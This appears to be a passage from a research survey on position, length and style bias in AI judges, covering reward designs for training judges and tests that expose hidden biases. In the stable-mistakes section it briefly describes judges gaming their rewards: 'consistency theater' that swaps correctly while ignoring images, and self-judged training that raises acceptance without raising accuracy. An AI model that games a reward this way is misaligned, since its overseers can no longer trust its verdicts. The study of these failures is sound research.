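Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and rollouts with a negative advantage less likely. Ordinary GRPO would treat the two orders of a swapped pair as different prompts, each with its own group. Xu and colleagues' method, EIS-GRPO, adds together two advantages for each rollout, one from its own order and one from both orders pooled. They used 16 rollouts per order.

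A smaller made-up group shows how this differs from the *J1* reward. A judge that leans toward A gives four verdicts in each order. It is right three times when the correct answer is at A and once when it is at B. For the *J1* reward, suppose training pairs each verdict with one from the other order, and the one correct verdict from the B order happens to be paired with a correct one from the A order.

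| Verdict | Number | Advantage, *J1* reward | Advantage, EIS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer at A: right, and its match is right | 1 | +1.73 | +1.58 |
| Correct answer at A: right, but its match is wrong | 2 | −0.58 | +1.58 |
| Correct answer at A: wrong | 1 | −0.58 | −2.73 |
| Correct answer at B: right | 1 | +1.73 | +2.73 |
| Correct answer at B: wrong | 3 | −0.58 | −1.58 |

Under the *J1* reward, one verdict in four earns a 1 in each order. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so a rewarded verdict gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73. Two correct verdicts get a negative advantage because the verdicts paired with them in the other order were wrong.

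Under EIS-GRPO, four of the eight verdicts are right, so the pooled part of the advantage is +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The correct verdict at B also gets 1.73 from its own order, which brings its total to 2.73. Correct verdicts at A get only 0.58 from theirs, because they are common there. The largest advantage therefore goes to the verdict that was right despite the judge's bias.

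The methods differ most when a judge outputs A all eight times. The *J1* reward is then zero for every verdict, so it provides no training signal. Ordinary GRPO provides none either, because all the rewards within each order are equal. The pooled part of EIS-GRPO still gives +1 to the four correct verdicts and −1 to the four wrong ones.

Xu and colleagues started from CompassJudger-7B and trained it on about 10,000 answer pairs.

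| Training | JudgeBench: strict pair score | JudgeBench: order consistency | ReasoningJudgeBench: strict pair score | ReasoningJudgeBench: order consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 68.9% | 37.7% | 68.6% |
| One order per pair, answer key balanced | 52.0% | 73.4% | 41.3% | 75.5% |
| Both orders as separate examples, twice the training time | 51.7% | 77.7% | 42.0% | 78.0% |
| Pooled advantage only | 49.1% | 69.4% | 38.0% | 68.6% |
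| EIS-GRPO | 56.9% | 81.1% | 45.0% | 80.5% |

EIS-GRPO came first on every measure. The pooled advantage alone gave almost no improvement, probably because it gives no extra credit for being right in the order that is harder for the judge. The number of rollouts also mattered. With 16 in total instead of 32, the strict score on ReasoningJudgeBench was 40.9%.

### Judges of images

*MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) extended the idea to a judge that compares responses containing images. The judge describes the images, checks each response's claims against its descriptions, and then scores both responses. To test for position bias, the training program swaps the responses and the matching parts of the judge's notes, and has the judge redo only the final evaluation and scores. The judge gets 1 point for preferring the correct response, another if it prefers the same response after the swap,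 and up to 0.2 for formatting.

Before Kumar and colleagues added the consistency reward, the model picked response A about twice as often as B during training, although the correct answers were balanced between the two. With the reward, it picked them nearly equally often. The finished judge scored 77.0% on Multimodal RewardBench 2, compared with 58.5% for the model it started from and 76.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. Kumar and colleagues also changed the prompt and trained the model on worked examples. They don't report a benchmark score for a version trained without the consistency reward, so we don't know how much of the 18.5-point gain came from that reward.

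### The risk of stable mistakes

A judge rewarded only for picking the same answer in both orders could learn to always pick the longer answer, even when it is wrong. The table shows the average reward per verdict under each rule, excluding any reward for formatting.

| Result on a swapped pair | Agreement only | *J1* | EIS-GRPO | *MJ1* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right in both orders | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
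| Right in one order | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wrong in both orders | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

*J1* and EIS-GRPO base the whole reward on correctness, so a judge earns nothing for making the same mistake in both orders. *MJ1* rewards consistency separately, so a judge that is wrong in both orders earns more than one whose verdict changes with the order. To limit this problem, Kumar and colleagues skip examples on which every original attempt was wrong. They also acknowledge that a model might learn "consistency theater", coherent reasoning that swaps correctly but ignores the images.

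*Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) gives a judge +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one, then adds λ if the verdicts agree across the two orders and subtracts λ if they don't. A judge that is right in only one order therefore gets −λ on average, and a judge that is wrong in both gets −1 + λ. The second reward is higher whenever λ is above one half.

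Even the *J1* reward favors stable guessing on questions the judge can't answer. Like the strict pair score, it gives more to a judge that always picks the longer answer than to one that guesses at random, and nothing to one that always says A. This may partly explain why the share of PPE pairs that the judge got wrong in both orders rose from 21.5% to 27.3%.

EIS-GRPO creates no such incentive, because all three ways of guessing earn 0.5 on average. But stable mistakes still increased, from 19.7% to 24.3% of pairs on JudgeBench and from 30.9% to 35.5% on ReasoningJudgeBench, assuming all verdicts were readable. On each test, the strict score rose by more than 7 points, but average accuracy rose by only about 1.5. Most of the improvement in the strict score therefore came from fewer flips, and more than a third of the pairs that stopped flipping became stable mistakes.

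Someone who keeps only consistent verdicts would still benefit from training, because it produced more of them and left them about as reliable as before. On JudgeBench, about 29% of the consistent verdicts were wrong before training and 30% after. On ReasoningJudgeBench, the figures were 45% and 44%.

Without an answer key, it is harder to tell whether a more consistent judge is also more accurate. *ConsistRM* (2026) trains judges using their own consistency as a signal and reports gains of 1.4 to 5.3 points in consistency under swapped orders, but some of that gain could come from making the same mistake in both orders. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), models were trained without an answer key, using their own judgments of maths answers as the reward. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at 20%.

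*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), however, found that rewarding a model for agreeing with its own other answers worked as well as rewarding it for matching an answer key. But the agreement there was between separate attempts at a question. A judge can pick the same answer in both orders just by following an irrelevant feature of the answers.

### Results on unfamiliar material

The gains extend beyond the training data, but they are often smaller there. Xu and colleagues trained on competition maths and on reading questions from ReClor, a set of logic problems taken from admission tests. On ReasoningJudgeBench, the strict score rose by 10.8 points on maths and 8.9 on multi-step deduction, where almost half the pairs come from a separate part of ReClor. It rose by 4.3 points on both specialist knowledge and everyday reasoning, which are less like the training data. On JudgeBench,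 however, the score rose by about 10 points on knowledge questions and fell slightly on maths.

The same training made CompassJudger worse at judging some conversations. Its score fell from 83.3% to 77.8% on a test of helpfulness and safety, and from 70.0% to 67.7% on long answers. Its score on summaries rose from 64.2% to 66.9%. Qwen2.5-7B, a weaker starting model, improved on all three.

Whitehouse and colleagues trained their judges on 17,000 chat prompts and 5,000 maths problems. For the chat prompts, a model wrote the worse response by answering an altered version of the request. With each pair shown in one random order, their main 8-billion-parameter judge gained 7 to 9 points over the original model on PPE's maths and general knowledge questions, but only 1 to 3 on graduate-level science, coding and instruction following. These gains reflect all of the training, so they don't show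 how well the benefit of the stricter reward carries over to each subject.

*MJ1* had no training examples from one of its four test categories, conversations that mix text and images. Its accuracy still rose 16 points there, compared with 19 to 20 in the other three. Kumar and colleagues don't report strict scores.

### When a biased judge trains another model

Position bias can also affect a model that learns from a judge's verdicts. In *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) mainly study how adding a worse image changes a judge's choice, but also compare one-order and two-order rewards. They trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium using verdicts from Qwen3-VL-8B, but did not train the judge. The generator made eight images per prompt, and the judge compared all 28 possible pairs.

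In the one-order version, the image with the lower number always appeared first, and the first image won 62.5% of comparisons. Image 1 therefore received an average reward of 0.625 and image 8 received 0.376, although the numbering had nothing to do with quality. In the two-order version, Chang and colleagues added the judge's log-odds for each image across both orders, and the average reward was 0.50 for every image number.

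They then used a separate model of human preferences to compare each trained generator's images with the original generator's.

| Reward | Win rate against the original generator |
|---|---|
| One order | 62.6% |
| Both orders, one vote per order | 63.2% |
| Both orders, log-odds added | 66.4% |

The one-order generator scored 3.84 points lower than the best one, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 7.5 over 16 training runs of each. People also preferred images from the two-order generator, but only in 54.6% of comparisons.

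Asking in both orders explains little of this lead by itself. With one vote per order, the gain was only 0.6 points, perhaps because conflicting votes became ties and the judge's stronger preference in one order was lost. Adding the log-odds keeps that information and gained a further 3.2 points, but this could be chance, since the interval runs from −0.5 to 6.9. Chang and colleagues say that noise from position bias is consistent with their results, but don't claim to have shown that it caused the difference.

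Adding the second order also lengthened each training step from 61.5 to 81.2 seconds. When both generators had the same computing time, the estimated lead shrank to about 2 points.

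## Errors that swapping the order cannot reveal

Swapping two answers changes only their positions. Each answer keeps its length, formatting, tone and wording, so a judge that relies on any of these picks the same answer in both orders. If the feature it relies on is common among correct answers, the judge also gets a good strict pair score.

Suppose a test has 200 pairs, and the correct answer is the longer one in 140 of them. A judge that always picks the longer answer is right in both orders on those 140 pairs and wrong in both orders on the other 60. Its strict score is 70% and its order consistency is 100%.

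Scoring the two groups of pairs separately exposes it:

| Judge | Strict score, correct answer longer | Strict score, correct answer shorter | All 200 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the longer answer | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Equally good at any length | 70% | 70% | 70% |

This applies the idea of the position gap to length. It works for any feature the tester can measure, as long as the test has enough pairs in which a judge relying on that feature would pick the wrong answer.

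### Formatting and length

Soumik (2026) measured several of these preferences in a study of ways to reduce bias. (The paper shares its main title, *Judging the Judges*, with the 2024 study by Shi and colleagues.) To test for style bias, Soumik had five judges compare 50 pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, which adds headings, bullet points and bold type. The judges saw each pair in both orders and could call a tie. To test for length bias, Soumik had them compare 50 short answers with expanded versions that added words but no new facts.

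Each bias score is the share of verdicts favoring the markdown or longer answer minus the share favoring the other answer. The last two columns come from a separate test on 400 MT-Bench comparisons.

| Judge | Style bias | Length bias | Ties when asked once | Ties when both orders must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 3% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 4% | 13% |
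| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 24% | 33% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 4% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 4% | 21% |

Position bias was at most 0.04 for every judge on the same scale. Requiring the same verdict in both orders changed style bias by no more than 0.06, as expected if the formatting stays with the answer.

Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so preferring it isn't necessarily a mistake. Soumik and a volunteer therefore judged 30 of the pairs. They preferred markdown 57% of the time, while every AI judge except GPT-4o preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. Two people are a small sample, and they agreed on only 53% of pairs. Soumik excluded a third participant, who had picked the first answer on all 30 pairs. Because the order was random, those picks split 14 to 16 between markdown and prose, so the style totals alone would have made this person look impartial.

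A judge that seems to prefer longer answers could instead prefer complete ones. To check, Soumik paired 25 full answers with versions cut to about 40% of their length, and every judge preferred the full answer at least 88% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama apparently recognize completeness but also reward padding. However, this test also needs to be run in both orders, because the full answer always came first and a judge that always picks the first answer would have scored 100%.

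Reducing one bias can increase another. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered Claude's style bias from 0.68 to 0.49, but raised GPT-4o's length bias from −0.04 to +0.26.

### Why the position score was so low

Soumik's position bias of at most 0.04 is far below the flip rates of 24% to 53% that other judges showed on summaries, largely because the two measures are defined differently. Soumik measured position bias on pairs of identical answers. A judge that notices the two texts are the same can call a tie and score zero, even if position strongly affects its choice between two different answers of similar quality. The score is also the difference between the shares of A and B picks, so picks of A on some pairs cancel picks of B on others.

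The same study contains evidence that order did affect verdicts. In the MT-Bench test, Soumik recorded a tie whenever the verdicts in the two orders disagreed. GPT-4o called 14 ties when asked once and had 83 under this rule. If its verdicts in the first order matched those from the single-order run, the verdict changed with the order in at least 69 comparisons, or about 18%. The minimum for the other judges is 8% to 13%.

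On LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better, the same rule in effect gives a strict pair score. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 73.4% in one order to 62.3% under this rule, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 83.5% to 76.0%. GPT-4o gave the lost correct verdicts in one order but not the other, which is the weakness that swapping is meant to find. Soumik instead concludes that swapping hurts on such tests because it discards correct verdicts, and advises against it.

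The 0.04 figure therefore supports only the claim that these five models don't systematically favor one side when two answers are identical. Style bias may still be the bigger problem for them, but these scores don't establish whether it is.

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tests newer judges, including Claude Opus 4.6. For position bias, it reports how consistently a judge picks the same answer when the order is swapped, but for every other bias it reports accuracy on altered pairs. A consistent judge can be wrong every time, so these results can't be compared to tell whether position bias is more or less severe than the others.

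### Rewriting answers to find other cues

A tester who suspects that a cue sways the judge can add it to one answer, without changing whether that answer is correct, and see whether the verdict changes. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* does this for a range of biases, including length, and also reports each judge's accuracy on the unaltered answers. Even strong models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were highly susceptible to several of these biases.

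The tester may not think of other cues at all. *BiasScope* (2026) automates the search for them by having a second model insert known biases into a set of answers, to provoke errors that could reveal unknown biases. *Auditing the Judge*, a November 2026 preprint by researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University, first looks for features that explain cases where judges disagreed with people. It then takes cases where they agreed, rewrites the answers to change one feature, and measures how often the judge reverses its choice.

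EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* gives the preprint's average reversal rates:

| Feature | Verdicts reversed |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive list format | 28.6% |
| Focus on implementation | 19.6% |
| Professional tone | 15.4% |
| Technical jargon | 8.3% |
| Narrative structure | 7.9% |

GPT-4o reversed 39.4% of its verdicts after the list rewrites and, in a separate test, 36.6% after changes in length. Some reversals could come from random variation or from a rewrite that made an answer better or worse. Neutral paraphrases of the same answers would show how many reversals to expect without the feature. The preprint also estimates each feature's effect and subtracts it from the judge's preference, which corrected about 31.8% of the shifts.

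Adding more judges may not help, because they can share the same preference. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) warn in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* that judges "may agree for the same wrong reason". The majority verdict of their 17 judges was wrong on 23.0% of MMLU items. They then ranked items by risk, using the judges' uncertainty, their disagreements, and their reactions to changes such as a swap or stricter instructions. Even in the half of items ranked safest, the majority was wrong on 6.2%. To find shared errors, the tester has to check some unanimous verdicts against reliable labels from another source.

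### Choosing an answer without the question

Some tests let an AI judge succeed without using the question. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Volodymyr Ovcharov studied 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's examination for appellate judges. Models saw only the options and had to pick the one most likely to be correct.

One question is about what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct option is to "perform minor everyday transactions". A wrong option replaces "minor" with "various", which is not legal language, so a model with legal knowledge could reject it without seeing the question.

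Claude Haiku 4.5 saw only the answer options, not the questions, and was right 38.3% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. It saw each set of options in eight random orders and was right all eight times on 1,419 questions. Guessing would achieve that on fewer than one question in the whole set. The model therefore met a much stricter standard than the strict pair score on those 1,419 questions without reading them. Length doesn't explain the result, since always choosing the option with the most words scored only 30.1%.

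A model could also beat chance by favoring a letter that is often correct. To distinguish this habit from using the content, Ovcharov took 400 questions and put the correct option at each of the four letters in turn. If a model ignores the content, its accuracies for the four letters add up to 100%, however strongly it prefers one letter. A sum above 100% by more than sampling error means the model used the content.

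| Model | Gap between best and worst letter | Sum of the four accuracies | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 18.0 points | 108.5% | 27.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.8 points | 142.7% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 points | 200.9% | 50.2% |

Nova Pro's sum is within sampling error of 100%. GPT-5.6 had the smallest position gap and gained the most from the options, while Sonnet had by far the largest gap and gained the second most. Ovcharov describes position preference and the use of option content as "orthogonal". Three models are too few to establish that the two are unrelated in general, but GPT-5.6's results show that a model with little position bias can still exploit the options.

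The strongest models could still answer many questions this way after the ones Haiku could answer were removed. Ovcharov discarded the questions that Haiku had answered correctly in at least five of the eight orders, and the 400 questions came from the 8,128 that remained. Haiku's accuracy on those 8,128, still without the question, was 20.4%, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 49.3%. Most of the other models scored about what they would have by following their letter preferences alone.

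The format of the options mattered more. LEXam, a set of Swiss law exam questions, has options such as "i and iii" that refer to statements in the question. GPT-5.6 and Sonnet both scored 22.8% without seeing the question, slightly below chance.

The companion test for swapped pairs is to run both orders with the question removed. A judge that can't tell from the answers alone which one is correct should average 50%, because its accuracies with the correct answer at A and at B must add up to 100%. A clearly higher average means that the answers partly reveal which one is correct. This is harder to interpret for long answers, since many restate the problem and a judge can then legitimately check the reasoning. A high score also doesn't show that a judge ignores the question when it has one. With the question visible, GPT-5.6 was right on about 96% of the filtered sample.

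### Adding a worse candidate

A swapped pair has only two answers, so it can't show how a judge behaves when it has to choose among more. Chang and colleagues tested this with judges of images. They gave each judge the three images that people had ranked highest for a prompt, then the same three plus a worse fourth. The same judge had rated the fourth image below the top two and had preferred each of those two to it in both orders. Adding the fourth image should not have changed which of the original images won.

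In one case, Qwen3-VL-32B switched its choice from image A to image B when the added image was one it had rated 1.1 out of 10. To measure how common this was, Chang and colleagues tried up to fifty worse images with each set, one at a time, and counted the sets where the winner depended on which image they added. As a control for noise, they repeated the test with fifty nearly identical copies of a single worse image.

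| Judge | Winner varied with fifty worse images | Winner varied with fifty near-copies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.1% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.5% | 17.1% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 33.6% | 10.1% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 45.3% | 18.1% |
| UnifiedReward-7B | 46.4% | 17.6% |

The added image almost never won. Any single worse image changed the winner about as often as a grey square did, so the judges seem to react to whatever else is in the message. Trying fifty images gives more chances to find one that changes the winner.

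Averaging over different image orders didn't solve the problem. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the difference between worse images and near-copies was still 24.7 points. When Chang and colleagues instead had the judges compare two images at a time in both orders, and calculated the winner from those comparisons, the difference was at most 1.4 points for any judge. The judges were open models whose choices came from first-token probabilities, so judges that write out their verdicts may behave differently.

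A strict pair score is therefore relevant to a judge that will compare answers in pairs, but it is weak evidence about one that will choose from a longer list. Choosing from a list needs a separate test that adds a worse candidate and uses near-copies as the control.

### Wrong answer keys

If the answer key is wrong for some pairs, even a perfect judge loses points. Let e be the share of pairs in which the key names the wrong answer. A judge that is always right then has a strict score of 1 − e, so errors in 5% of the key limit it to 95%. For other judges, if the key's errors are unrelated to their own,

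measured strict score = (1 − e) × share truly right in both orders + e × share truly wrong in both orders

The second term appears because, when the key is wrong, the judge gets credit for picking the wrong answer in both orders. Order consistency doesn't depend on the key, so it can't reveal that the key is wrong.

The Ukrainian exam shows several ways an answer key can fail. The commission that publishes the questions had withdrawn 385 of them, about 3%. Ovcharov extracted the rest with one program and checked them with another, which confirmed the key for 98.4%. That check can find copying errors but not legal mistakes in the key. Four of the published questions also contain two identical options, and a swapped pair built from those options would have no correct choice.

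Pairs that a strong judge gets wrong in both orders are the best place to look for key errors. Suppose a judge is truly right in both orders on 90% of pairs, flips on 5% and is wrong in both on 5%, and the key is wrong for 2%. The share of pairs that it appears to get wrong in both orders is

0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 90% = 6.7%

Key errors account for 1.8 of those 6.7 points, or about 27%, so an expert who rechecks these pairs will find errors about 13 times as often as in a random sample. But correcting only these pairs can never lower the judge's score, because it leaves the pairs where the judge and the key are both wrong. The expert should also recheck some pairs that the judge appeared to get right, without knowing which answer it chose.
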